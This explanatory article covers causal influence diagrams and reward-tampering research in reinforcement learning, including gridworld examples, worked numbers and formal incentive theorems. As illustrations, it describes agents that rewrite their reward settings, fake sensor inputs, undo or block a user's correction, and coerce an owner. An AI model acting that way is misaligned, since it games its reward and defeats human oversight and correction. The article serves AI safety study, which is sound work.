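# Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to tamper with rewards

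## Influence diagrams and the parts of a reward process

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's observations, its actions, their results and the score it gets. Its arrows show which nodes can affect which others, and what the agent knows when it acts. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have used these diagrams to study reward tampering. A system that learns from rewards tampers when it raises its reward by interfering with whatever produces the reward, instead of by doing the task its designers intended. Researchers can draw the diagram before anyone trains the system, and use it to examine whether the system could have an incentive to tamper.

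### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a decision-maker, called the agent, by scoring what it does. Whatever the agent interacts with is called the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives this loop as the start of the learning cycle that most reinforcement learning algorithms share.

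A policy is the agent's rule for which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, so an action that brings no reward now can still be best if it leads to states that bring more later.

Training is the phase in which an algorithm adjusts the policy based on the rewards. Deployment is the phase in which the agent does its job. The two can overlap. For example, a warehouse robot may keep learning while it works, which researchers call online learning. In offline training, the developers gather data, train on it, and freeze the policy before release, after which the system no longer needs to receive rewards. Much of the theory of reward tampering starts from the online case. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in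 Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) model an agent that learns during deployment. They expect many of their results to carry over "in some form" to offline training, but leave the details to others.

### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a gridworld, a toy environment made of square cells. It holds one agent, one diamond, three rocks and a goal area in a corner. The agent pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from the neighbouring cell. At every time step $t$ the reward is

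$$R_t = \#\text{diamonds in goal area} - \#\text{rocks in goal area}.$$

The agent receives a reward at every step, so it earns more by getting a diamond to the goal area sooner. In an episode with 20 states, if the diamond arrives in state 8 and stays there, the agent collects 1 in each of states 8 through 20, for a total of 13. If the agent also pushes a rock in at state 12, the rock cancels the diamond's reward from then on, and the total drops to 4. The designers want diamonds and no rocks in the goal area. In this version, the reward matches what they want, and the agent cannot change the reward formula.

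A causal influence diagram of this environment needs three types of node. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent what the agent maximises (here, the rewards), and round chance nodes represent everything else. For a run with three states, the diagram has three chance nodes $S_1, S_2, S_3$ for the layout of the grid at each step, two decision nodes $A_1, A_2$ for the moves in between, and three utility nodes $R_1, R_2, R_3$.

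The diagram has two kinds of arrow. A solid arrow goes into a chance or utility node and stands for causal influence. Each layout depends on the previous layout and the move the agent just made, so $S_1$ and $A_1$ have arrows into $S_2$, and $S_2$ and $A_2$ have arrows into $S_3$. Each reward depends on the current layout, which gives $S_1 \to R_1$, $S_2 \to R_2$ and $S_3 \to R_3$. A dotted arrow, called an information link, goes into a decision node and shows what the agent can see before choosing, which is the only information the policy can use. The information links here are $S_1 \to A_1$ and $S_2 \to A_2$.

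The graph is only a skeleton. To get numbers out of it, someone has to supply a probability distribution for each chance node given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), and the agent supplies the policy $\pi$. If $T$ stands for the rule by which layouts follow one another, the probability of any particular run is

$$P(S_1)\,\pi(A_1 \mid S_1)\,T(S_2 \mid S_1, A_1)\,\pi(A_2 \mid S_2)\,T(S_3 \mid S_2, A_2),$$

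and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of $R_1 + R_2 + R_3$.

A directed path is a route through the graph that follows the arrows forwards. One directed path from $A_1$ is $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, since the first move changes the layout and the reward depends on the layout. Another is $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, and a third passes through the agent's later choice, $A_1 \to S_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. No directed path leads from $A_1$ to $R_1$, because the first reward depends on the layout before the agent moved.

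Most of the diagram's information is in its missing arrows. An arrow from X to Y means only that Y may depend directly on X, while a missing arrow rules out direct influence. For instance, there is no arrow from $S_1$ to $S_3$, so once the layout and move at step 2 are settled, the earlier layout makes no further difference. There is also no arrow from $A_1$ to $R_2$, so the move affects the reward only through the layout it produces. A missing dotted arrow means that the agent does not know the variable's value when it makes the decision. If the agent does not know in advance how its moves change the grid, Everitt and colleagues add a chance node for the unknown rule, with solid arrows into the later layouts and no dotted arrow into either decision. The second decision also gains dotted arrows from the earlier layout, action and reward, since the agent can now learn about the rule from past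 experience.

### Interventions, and where the diagrams come from

"Causal influence" here has the meaning that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. X influences Y if changing X from outside the system would change Y. Such a change is called an intervention, written $do(X = x)$. It replaces the rule that normally produces X with a fixed value and leaves every other rule unchanged.

Observing a variable gives evidence about both its causes and its effects, but intervening on it influences only its effects. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, illustrates this with a lawn. A sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on and has a 30% chance of turning green if it is off, so it is green 51% of the time ($0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3$). A passer-by who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler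 was on from 30% to about 59% ($0.3 / 0.51$). A passer-by who paints the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 30%. Turning the sprinkler on, however, does make the grass green. Because influence runs only forwards along the arrows, directed paths matter for working out what an agent can bring about.

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the study of how people and firms should choose under uncertainty. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the invention to the mid-1970s and describe it as a replacement for awkward manipulations of decision trees. Their original paper, *Influence Diagrams* (1984), presented the diagrams as descriptions of a problem that a computer could process and people with no technical training could read. In these diagrams, an arrow into a chance node meant only that one quantity was statistically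 relevant to another, not that it caused the other.

An ordinary influence diagram can leave out a causal effect. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (written in 1994, online since 2013), Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a coin toss. Their diagram has one node for the bet, heads or tails, and one for whether the bettor wins, but none for the coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever side the bettor picks, so an ordinary influence diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win, even though switching the bet on any particular toss would switch the result. Heckerman and Shachter therefore added a requirement that once the values of a node's parents are settled, the node must take the same value whatever the decision-maker does. Adding the arrow makes the coin diagram meet this requirement. They called diagrams that meet it "causal influence diagrams", long before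 the name was used in AI safety.

The modern causal influence diagram takes its squares and diamonds from decision analysis and the meaning of its arrows from Pearl. A causal graph needs only a small change to become an influence diagram. The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) starts with a causal graph in which rain affects a sprinkler and both affect the grass, with a probability table for each node. It turns this into an influence diagram by deleting the sprinkler's table and letting an agent fill it in. Once the agent has settled on a policy, that policy supplies the missing table and the diagram is an ordinary causal graph again.

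### What produces the reward

In the rocks-and-diamonds diagram, the layout directly determines the reward. In a working system, something has to compute the reward, and Everitt and colleagues divide this reward process into parts. The implemented reward function is the rule that computes the reward, typically a program running on a computer near the agent. The program needs inputs, such as camera images or position readings, because it has no direct access to the state of the world. People may also be able to correct or retrain the program through ratings, demonstrations or software updates. This feedback matters because good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often train them on human judgements. The intended reward function is the rule the designers want the implemented one to match, but the agent receives the output of the implemented one.

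A taxi meter has the same parts. The tariff stored in the meter is the implemented reward function, and the pulses from a sensor on the wheel are its inputs. If the city also resets the tariff every year after surveying passengers, the survey is the feedback. The city intends to pay drivers for taking people where they want to go.

*Reward-function tampering* means improperly changing the implemented reward function, its code or the process that updates it. Older writing often calls this wireheading. A driver who reprograms the meter to charge double is tampering in this way. Everitt and colleagues give a software example, a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough player could use it to rewrite the score.

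*Reward-input tampering* means improperly changing the information about the world that the reward function receives. The taxi driver leaves the tariff unchanged but fits a device that sends extra pulses to the meter, which then charges the correct rate for kilometres the taxi didn't travel. In the paper's hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

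*Feedback tampering* means improperly influencing the human or automated feedback from which a reward function is learned. For example, the driver gives sweets to passengers who will tell the survey that fares are too low. This is a form of reward-function tampering because it changes the tariff in the meter. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write one itself.

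The word "improperly" matters in these definitions because an agent can also affect its reward process in harmless ways. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera sees, and a user who corrects a reward function after watching the robot has, in a sense, responded to the robot's influence. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from harmless influence by referring to the designers' assumptions. Designers count on certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the source code alone, and hope that under those conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers with the function when it makes one of those conditions fail. It tampers with the inputs when it pushes the relation between the task-relevant facts and the readings outside the intended range. Taping a picture of a diamond over the lens is input tampering, even though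 the camera still accurately records whatever is in front of it. Tampering therefore can't be identified from the physics alone, because it depends on a prior judgement about which part of the world is the reward function and what its designers were relying on.

### Tampering and exploiting a flawed reward

A taxi driver can also earn more by taking a longer route, because the city pays by distance although it wanted prompt arrival. The tariff is unchanged, the sensor is accurate and no one has manipulated the survey. In the gridworld, the equivalent would be a designer who forgot the minus sign in front of the term for rocks in the reward formula. An agent that then filled the goal area with rocks would be maximising exactly the incorrect formula it was given.

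In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this reward gaming and treat it and tampering as two types of "reward hacking". Their example of gaming is a boat-racing agent that exploited a misspecified reward, and their example of tampering is the *Super Mario* bug. The distinction is clear for tampering with the reward function but less clear for tampering with its inputs. The 2021 paper says at the outset that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later describes reward-input tampering as a specific variety of gaming, in which false information fools the reward function. It is still useful to treat the two problems separately, because an agent may overwrite even a correct reward function, and an agent with no reason to overwrite a bad one will keep pursuing it. The diagrams in this line of work deal with tampering and leave open the problem of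 writing a good reward function.

Influence diagrams are meant to settle whether an agent would benefit from tampering with its reward. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to bring something about if the agent can cause it and if it in turn increases the reward the agent observes. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a gardener, Mr Jones, who would like to control the weather for the sake of his lawn but can't, though he can water the grass with his sprinkler. An agent acting in the world may likewise be able to affect the computer that calculates its reward. The three-step diagram above has no node for that computer or for the rule it runs, so it cannot represent an action that alters either one. A diagram that includes them can be used to check whether, in a given training set-up, any path from the agent's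 actions to its reward runs through the reward function, its inputs or the feedback that shapes it.

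## The first diagrams that place the reward function inside the environment, 2018–2019

Researchers wrote about agents that interfere with their own rewards years before anyone drew the problem as a diagram. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device in the environment that lets an agent rewrite the observations it is about to receive. The agent can use the box to see whatever it likes, including a perfect score. Ring and Orseau argued that agents built to maximise reward, reach a goal quickly or predict their observations would all choose to use the box. A fourth kind, which seeks knowledge, would not use it consistently. Bill Hibbard, who discusses their results in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), says the arguments fall short of complete proofs, though they are stated formally.

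Hibbard's remedy was to compute utility (the quantity the agent maximises) from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) he illustrates this with the example of his dogs. He wants them to be well, and he judges their wellbeing from a mental model built from everything he has seen. A device that merely showed him happy dogs would make that model less accurate without helping the dogs, so he has reason to avoid it.

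But it matters which part of the model the utility depends on. Everitt and Hutter give a counterexample in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their set-up, the state $s$ of the world includes a delusion $d_s$, a function that alters the reward on its way to the agent. Take the utility function $u(s) = d_s(u'(s))$, where $u'$ is the reward before any alteration. This function depends only on the state of the world, yet it reaches its maximum of 1 in every state where the delusion turns all rewards into 1. To rule this out, the utility has to depend on an inner part of the state that excludes the delusion. (Hibbard told them that his own proposal was different in spirit from this inner-state version.)

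Everitt and Hutter point out a second gap in Hibbard's argument, which covers only an agent that uses its delusion to satisfy a utility function directly. Daniel Dewey had proposed in 2011 that an agent should be unsure which of several utility functions is right, and learn from evidence. Such an agent could use a delusion to shift the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

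Later models of corrupted reward gave each state two rewards, a true one and the one the agent observes. These models can represent a wrong reward, but they represent a faked camera image, a rewritten program and an overwritten score in the same way, as one number in place of another. This made it hard to tell which of these a proposed design prevented, and under what assumptions.

### Colouring the arrows

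Everitt and Hutter (2018) try to sort the failures by cause in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. They draw a causal graph with a node for everything the agent could alter. For each node that is a function, such as the reward function, they ask whether the designers could have specified it wrongly, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent could modify it. They ask similar questions about signals and states.

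In the simplest case, a person writes a reward function before the agent starts work. A green arrow from the agent's action to the state of the world shows how the designers want the agent to earn reward. Red arrows run from the action to the reward function, the observation and the reward signal. Each red arrow comes with hypothetical examples. In one, a program that administers computer systems finds a variable in memory that exactly tracks its reward. It raises the variable, then starts encrypting the system so that nothing can lower the variable again. In another, a surveillance agent that is rewarded when it sees less crime short-circuits its cameras.

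The red arrows remain even when a person hands out the rewards. In another scenario, a household robot gets its reward from a remote control that works only with its owner's fingerprint and sends the reward over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one each time the reward is below the maximum.

The formal result behind these stories is short. Suppose the agent maximises $\sum_k \gamma^k r_k$, where each reward $r_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. No history can beat one in which every reward is 1. Any such history is therefore optimal, whatever the agent corrupted to get it. Everitt and Hutter also define misalignment as the expected absolute difference between the agent's utility and the human's, after putting both on a common scale, and show that

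$$\text{value to the human} \;\ge\; \text{value by the agent's own measure} - \text{misalignment}.$$

This is only a lower bound. A weak agent with a bad objective can still be useful, and Everitt and Hutter think that was true of most AI systems of the time. They expect the value to the human to fall quickly as misalignment increases once an agent is capable enough to optimise its own measure thoroughly.

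The person drawing the graph, however, chooses the colours. A red arrow means that the agent might have an unintended effect there. Unlike influence diagrams, the graph has no separate symbols for what the agent chooses and what it maximises. In August 2019 Everitt and Hutter replaced the report with the first version of their paper on reward tampering, which uses causal influence diagrams throughout. Kumar and Krakovna are co-authors of the 2021 journal version.

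### A reward function the agent can change

The first of the paper's two tampering models splits the world into the settings of the reward function and everything else. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the settings in force at step $t$, and $S_t$ for the rest of the state. The agent then receives

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

while the reward its designers want it to earn is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ is the intended setting. $R$ is the general form of the formula and never changes.

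For a run with three states, this adds the nodes $\Theta_1, \Theta_2, \Theta_3$ to the ordinary diagram of layouts, moves and rewards. Each $\Theta_t$ has an arrow into the reward $R_t$ and another into the next setting, $\Theta_{t+1}$. The agent's move $A_t$ also has an arrow into $\Theta_{t+1}$, since it may change the settings, and so does $S_t$, since the agent has to be in the right place to do it. People can change the settings too, to bring them closer to what they want. With both influences in one rule, the update is

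$$\Theta_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid \Theta_t, S_t, A_t, \Theta_*).$$

Nothing the agent does has an arrow into $\Theta_*$.

The first move can now affect later rewards in two ways. It can change the layout, as in the ordinary diagram, and the designers want the agent to do this. It can also change the settings, through $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ and $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$. An agent that maximises the sum of the $R_t$ has no reason to prefer changing the layout.

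The model has no arrow from $\Theta_t$ to $S_{t+1}$, so the settings affect the agent's score but do not directly affect the rest of the world. This is a simplification, because if other parties can read an agent's source code, they may decide whether to make a deal with it based on its reward function. Changing the function could then be part of doing the job well.

Everitt and colleagues changed their treatment of $\Theta_*$ between the 2019 and 2021 versions. In the 2019 gridworld, the initial settings are correct by assumption, so any change makes things worse. In the 2021 version, the intended function has its own node, and the first implemented function may be an imperfect attempt at it, so some changes could be improvements. They also replaced the term "incentive" to tamper with "instrumental goal". The 2019 version treats tampering with feedback as a separate problem from tampering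 with the reward function, while the 2021 version has just two types, tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs.

### Rocks, diamonds and two extra tiles

To make this concrete, the 2019 paper adds two special tiles to the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, one for each type of object. The reward becomes

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot \#\text{diamonds in goal area} + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot \#\text{rocks in goal area}.$$

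The diamond setting starts at $+1$ and the rock setting at $-1$. When the agent steps on a tile, the corresponding setting flips sign. The paper's figure shows one diamond and three rocks. With the diamond setting left at $+1$, the rewards per step are:

| In the goal area | Rock setting | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond and three rocks | −1 | −2 | −2 |
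| Three rocks | +1 | 3 | −3 |
| Diamond and three rocks | +1 | 4 | −2 |

The agent can get a reward of at most 1 per step without touching the tiles. If it flips the rock tile and then pushes everything into the goal area, it can get 4 per step, though its designers would score the resulting state at −2.

The detour takes time, though, so tampering yields more reward only if the episode is long enough. In the earlier example, an honest agent got the diamond into the goal area in state 8 and collected 13 over 20 states. Suppose an agent that visits the rock tile first gets the diamond into the goal area in state 11 and the three rocks in states 14, 16 and 18. Over the same 20 states, it collects $10 + 7 + 5 + 3 = 25$, although its intended total is $10 - 15 = -5$. If the episode ended at state 15, the honest agent would be ahead by 8 to 7, but from state 16 onwards the tampering agent leads.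 Over 100 states, the honest agent would collect 93 and the tampering agent 345.

The paper's 2019 conclusion is that "Standard RL agents may have a reward function tampering incentive"; Claim 1 is the equivalent in the 2021 version. The conclusion says "may" because a path through $\Theta_2$ only makes tampering possible. Whether tampering increases the agent's reward depends on the numerical values in the model, and it can't if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward. Stating exactly when the incentive exists requires a formal definition of an incentive.

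DeepMind's public collection of toy environments, *ai safety gridworlds*, has included a working version of this gridworld since August 2019. The code keeps two scores. The visible reward for each object in the goal area is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the tiles. A hidden score, which the agent never sees, always counts a diamond as $+1$ and a rock as $-1$. The environment reports the hidden score as the agent's performance, so this score serves as the intended reward.

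Everitt and colleagues also ran a learning agent in a variant where the reward rule is written in words on the grid, and the agent can push the words around. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the plan that earns the most reward is to push the reward word first and then collect rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly discovered this, earning a high reward but doing badly at collecting diamonds. The experiment confirms that an ordinary learner will tamper with its reward rule if doing so takes few steps and greatly increases its reward. It provides little evidence of how often a real system would come across such an opportunity, because here the agent could reach the reward rule by moving a few cells.

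### When a person corrects the settings

Now suppose the designers mistakenly set both settings to $+1$ at the start. The user notices and changes the rock setting to $-1$ from state 11 onwards. The episode again has 20 states, and we assume for simplicity that whatever the agent collects is in the goal area from state 8 and can't be removed.

An agent that collects only the diamond receives 1 per step before and after the correction, for a total of 13. An agent that collects all four objects receives 4 per step for three states and then −2 per step for the next ten, for a total of −8. If the agent knows that the correction is coming and can't interfere with it, its best plan is the one the designers want, even though the initial settings were wrong.

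If the agent can reach the rock tile, it can collect everything, wait for the correction and flip the setting back in time for state 13. It would then receive $3 \times 4 = 12$, then $2 \times (-2) = -4$, then $8 \times 4 = 32$, for a total of 40, while the intended total is −26. The agent would receive even more by stopping the user from making the correction, because each step gives it 6 more reward under the uncorrected setting than under the corrected one.

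### Inputs the agent can change

In the second model the reward function is safe but has to rely on sensors. The paper describes this as a partially observed process, since the agent can't see the state directly either. The observation at step $t$ is

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t),$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ stands for whatever determines how the state produces the reading, such as the position of a camera or the software behind it. The reward is now $R(O_t; \Theta)$, with the settings $\Theta$ held fixed. The agent's move can change $\Theta^O_{t+1}$ as well as $S_{t+1}$.

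The intended path is now $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ and the tampering path is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, so both go through the observation. In the first model, the two paths met only at the reward, and the settings on the tampering path were software that the designers had written. Here the designers can't just discount the observation, because the agent's intended work also affects the reward through it. The relation between the world and a camera image is also far more complicated than a reward formula, and mostly outside the designers' control.

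In the gridworld, input tampering means faking diamonds. The formula still gives $+1$ for a diamond and $-1$ for a rock, but it counts the objects that appear in the observation. If the agent can make the empty goal area appear to hold three diamonds, it receives 3 per step without pushing anything, while the intended reward is 0. Bringing in the real diamond would have earned 1. The 2021 version generalizes this in Claim 6, which states that a standard agent may also have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.

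### Who decides what counts as the reward function

Both models split the state into parts, which an ordinary decision process does not do. If $\bar S_t = (S_t, \Theta_t)$ is the whole state of the first model, the process has states $\bar S_t$, moves $A_t$, transition probabilities and a reward for each state, exactly like the unmodified gridworld. Walking to the rock tile is just another move that leads to states with higher rewards. An algorithm that solves the process will find the plan worth 25, but nothing in the solution marks that plan as tampering.

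The process does not determine how to split the state into $S_t$ and $\Theta_t$, because any reward that depends on the whole state fits many different splits. One could put everything into $S_t$ and leave $\Theta_t$ constant, so that no action ever changes the reward function, or put everything into $\Theta_t$, so that pushing a diamond into the goal area counts as rewriting the reward function. The transition probabilities and the rewards are the same in both cases.

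The idea for the gridworld with pushable words came from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which some of the rules are written as words on the board. Players are supposed to win the game by pushing these words around. In the gridworld, however, pushing the word is tampering, because the user wanted diamonds and the word was meant to convey that to the agent.

Labelling the right node is still not enough, because some changes to the reward function are legitimate. When the user changes the rock setting from $+1$ to $-1$ and the agent changes it back, both are changing the same variable between the same two values. The designers were counting on the user to make such corrections and on the agent not to reverse them. A setting of $+1$ can also arise without tampering, as it did before the correction, when the designers had made a mistake.

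An analyst can also miss a route to reward by leaving out a node it runs through. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge one such omission in their own models, which take time steps as given, with one reward per step. An agent that could influence when the steps occur might speed them up while rewards are high and slow them down while rewards are low, collecting more reward without changing the layout, the settings or the sensors.

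## The graphical test for an incentive to control a variable, 2019–2021

If a path runs from the agent's decision through the reward function to the reward, tampering could increase the reward. To apply this reasoning to any variable in any diagram, researchers needed a general definition of an incentive. Their 2019 definition was too broad because it included variables the agent can't affect. In 2020 they replaced it with a narrower one, which can be tested by checking whether the diagram has a path from the decision through the variable to the reward.

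### Value of control

Suppose the agent could choose how some variable X behaves, on top of making its usual decision. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, said that the agent has an "intervention incentive" on X if this extra power would raise the highest expected utility it can reach:

$$\max_{\pi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_g] \;>\; \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U].$$

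Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $U$ is its total utility, and $g$ is a new rule for producing X from its parents in the graph. Decision analysts already called the difference between the two sides the value of control.

The paper's running example is a program that recommends a daily calorie intake and whose utility is the user's fitness. Fitness depends on calorie intake and physical activity. The program can't observe activity directly, but it sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance based entirely on that count. Its utility would rise if the user exercised more. Better tracker firmware would also raise it, because a more accurate step count would allow a better recommendation. A better distance estimate wouldn't help, because the estimate adds no information to the step count.

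The graphical test for value of control first removes every information link that an optimal decision can ignore, such as the one from the distance estimate. It then checks for a directed path from X to a utility node. If there is one, X has value of control in at least one model with that graph; otherwise, it has none in any of them.

But in this diagram the recommendation affects neither the tracker's firmware nor how much the user exercises. The definition covers any variable the agent would like to control, whether or not it can. Everitt and colleagues knew this, and compared such incentives to wishing that gravity were weaker. They included these variables because a diagram only approximates reality, and a capable agent may find a route that its designers left out. Their example was the *Super Mario* bug.

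Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that the 2019 definition overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it has no way to do so. Similarly, in the tampering diagrams, the node for the intended reward function has value of control, because if the designers wanted something easier, their corrections would change and the reward would go up. Yet no arrow leads from the agent's actions to that node.

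The 2019 paper applies the test to a question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers. Such a system might make self-fulfilling predictions. If investors trust it and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, they may withdraw their money and cause the bankruptcy. Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, tosses a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The diagram therefore has no path from the state of the world to the reward on heads, and no path from the answer to the state of the world on tails. By the value-of-control test, the system has no incentive to control the state of the world on heads but does have one on tails, where that state still affects the reward. Everitt and colleagues had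 to explain in words that the system has no way to act on this incentive. A test that required both the ability to influence the world and a benefit from doing so would find no incentive in either case.

### Nested counterfactuals

To build such a test, Carey and colleagues had to isolate the part of a decision's effect that passes through one variable. In their example, a lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects test results both directly and through attendance.

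Suppose online lectures are recorded, in-person lectures are not, and a student attends only if there is no recording. The student scores 40 without any help, 30 points more for attending and 10 points more if a recording is available. If the lecture is in person, the student attends and scores 70. If it is online, the student stays at home and scores 50. Now keep the lecture in person, but set attendance to what it would have been if the lecture had been online. The student stays at home with no recording and scores 40. The drop from 70 to 40 is the effect that going online has through attendance alone.

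This last score is called a nested counterfactual because one hypothetical is inside another. If $T$ is the test score, $A$ is attendance and $l$ is the decision to go online, then $A_l$ is what attendance would be under $l$, and $T_{A_l}$ is what the score would be if attendance took that value while the lecture itself stayed as it was.

Calculating this takes more than probability tables. A table can show that 80% of attempts at a task succeed, but not whether a particular failed attempt would have succeeded under a different decision. Carey and colleagues therefore use a structural causal influence model, in which every node except the decision has a function that determines its exact value from its parents and a separate noise variable. The noise variables are independent of one another and contain all the randomness in the model, so two hypothetical situations can have the same noise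 values.

### The definition and the theorem

In this kind of model, $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if X took the value that some decision $d$ would have given it, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. Carey and colleagues say there is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some alternative decision $d$ and some possible set of observations $pa$ for which

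$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

The right-hand side is what an optimal agent expects after seeing $pa$. The left-hand side is what it would expect if only X and whatever X affects were different. The two sides may differ in either direction, so an incentive exists whether the change to X would hurt the agent or help it. The condition has to hold for every optimal policy because, if X made no difference under one of them, the agent could do as well as possible without using X.

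*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) renamed this the instrumental control incentive, since the agent uses X as a tool for getting utility. Its version fixes the observations $pa$ in advance and leaves the choice of $d$ implicit. The paper describes the incentive as a hybrid of two older ideas, whether X is useful to control and whether the decision can affect X.

A diagram *admits* the incentive if at least one model with that graph contains it. The theorem is short:

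A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

The counterfactual oracle passes this test because the path from its answer through the world to its reward is always broken. If the coin lands heads, the world does not affect the reward, and if it lands tails, the answer does not affect the world.

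The first half of the proof, soundness, shows that if there is no such path, then no model with that graph contains the incentive. If the path is missing, then either the decision has no directed path to X, or X has no directed path to any utility node, since joining two such paths would give the missing one. If the decision has no path to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so $X_d = X$ for every setting of the noise, and therefore $U_{X_d} = U$. If X has no path to utility, then the decision may change X, but X doesn't affect $U$, so again $U_{X_d} = U$. In both cases the two expectations are equal for every policy, optimal or not.

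Completeness is the converse claim that if the path exists, at least one model has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove it by constructing such a model. Let the path be $D = Z_0 \to Z_1 \to \dots \to Z_n = U$, with X somewhere along it. The agent chooses 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the node before it, and every node off the path is always 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the nodes after X would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0 rather than 1, so the incentive exists.

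This construction shows that no other test based on the graph alone could be sharper, because any test that cleared a variable on a path from the decision to the reward would be wrong for at least one model. It is not a realistic model of a reward process, because on the path through the reward function, the reward just copies the reward function's setting and the task is irrelevant.

### Working or tampering

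A small model with invented numbers illustrates what the definition measures. An agent chooses once whether to work or tamper. If it works, it completes the task with probability 0.8 and leaves the reward function alone. If it tampers, the task stays undone, and it alters the reward function with probability $q$. The original function gives a reward of 1 if the task is done and 0 if it isn't. The altered one always gives 1. The diagram has four arrows, from the decision to the task state and the reward function, and from each of these to the reward.

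Suppose tampering always succeeds ($q = 1$). Tampering is then the optimal decision, since it yields 1 and working yields 0.8. The test for an incentive on the reward function keeps the decision to tamper but gives the reward function the value it would have had if the agent had worked. The function is now intact and the task is undone, so the reward falls from 1 to 0, and the incentive exists. The same test on the task state makes the task done with probability 0.8, but the altered function gives a reward of 1 regardless, so there is no incentive on the task state.

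If tampering succeeds with probability 0.7, an optimal agent works and never touches the reward function, because working has an expected reward of 0.8 and tampering only 0.7. Now suppose the agent works but the reward function takes the value that tampering would have given it. The agent then gets nothing only if both the task and the tampering fail, so its expected reward is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.94$. Because this differs from the 0.8 it expects from working alone, the agent still has an incentive to control the reward function.

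No decision available to the agent yields 0.94, because it can't work and tamper at the same time. The figure shows that control of the reward function would be useful to the agent, but the optimal decision also depends on what the agent gives up to get that control. An instrumental control incentive on the reward function therefore doesn't imply that an optimal agent will tamper. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $q$.

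| Chance that tampering succeeds | Optimal decision | Expected reward | With the reward function as under the other decision | With the task state as under the other decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.001 | Work | 0.8 | 0.8002 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Work | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Tamper | 0.9 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | Tamper | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent has an incentive wherever a figure in the last two columns differs from the expected reward. With $q = 0.9$, for example, the agent tampers but still has an incentive to control the task state, because a finished task would earn reward in the one case in ten where tampering fails.

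Value of control can differ from the instrumental control incentive. With $q = 1$, the agent already gets the maximum reward, so direct control of the reward function would add nothing and its value of control is zero. The agent still has an instrumental control incentive, because it gets that maximum only by altering the function. With $q = 0.7$, direct control would let the agent both work and have the altered function, raising its expected reward from 0.8 to 1.

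### What a graph can rule out

All five rows of the table share the same graph, with a path from the decision through the reward function to the reward. In the first row, there is no incentive to control the reward function because tampering never works. In the last row, there is no incentive to control the task state. The functions behind an arrow may make its influence zero or, as in the last row, irrelevant. This is why Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, use diagrams only to assert that an instrumental goal is absent.

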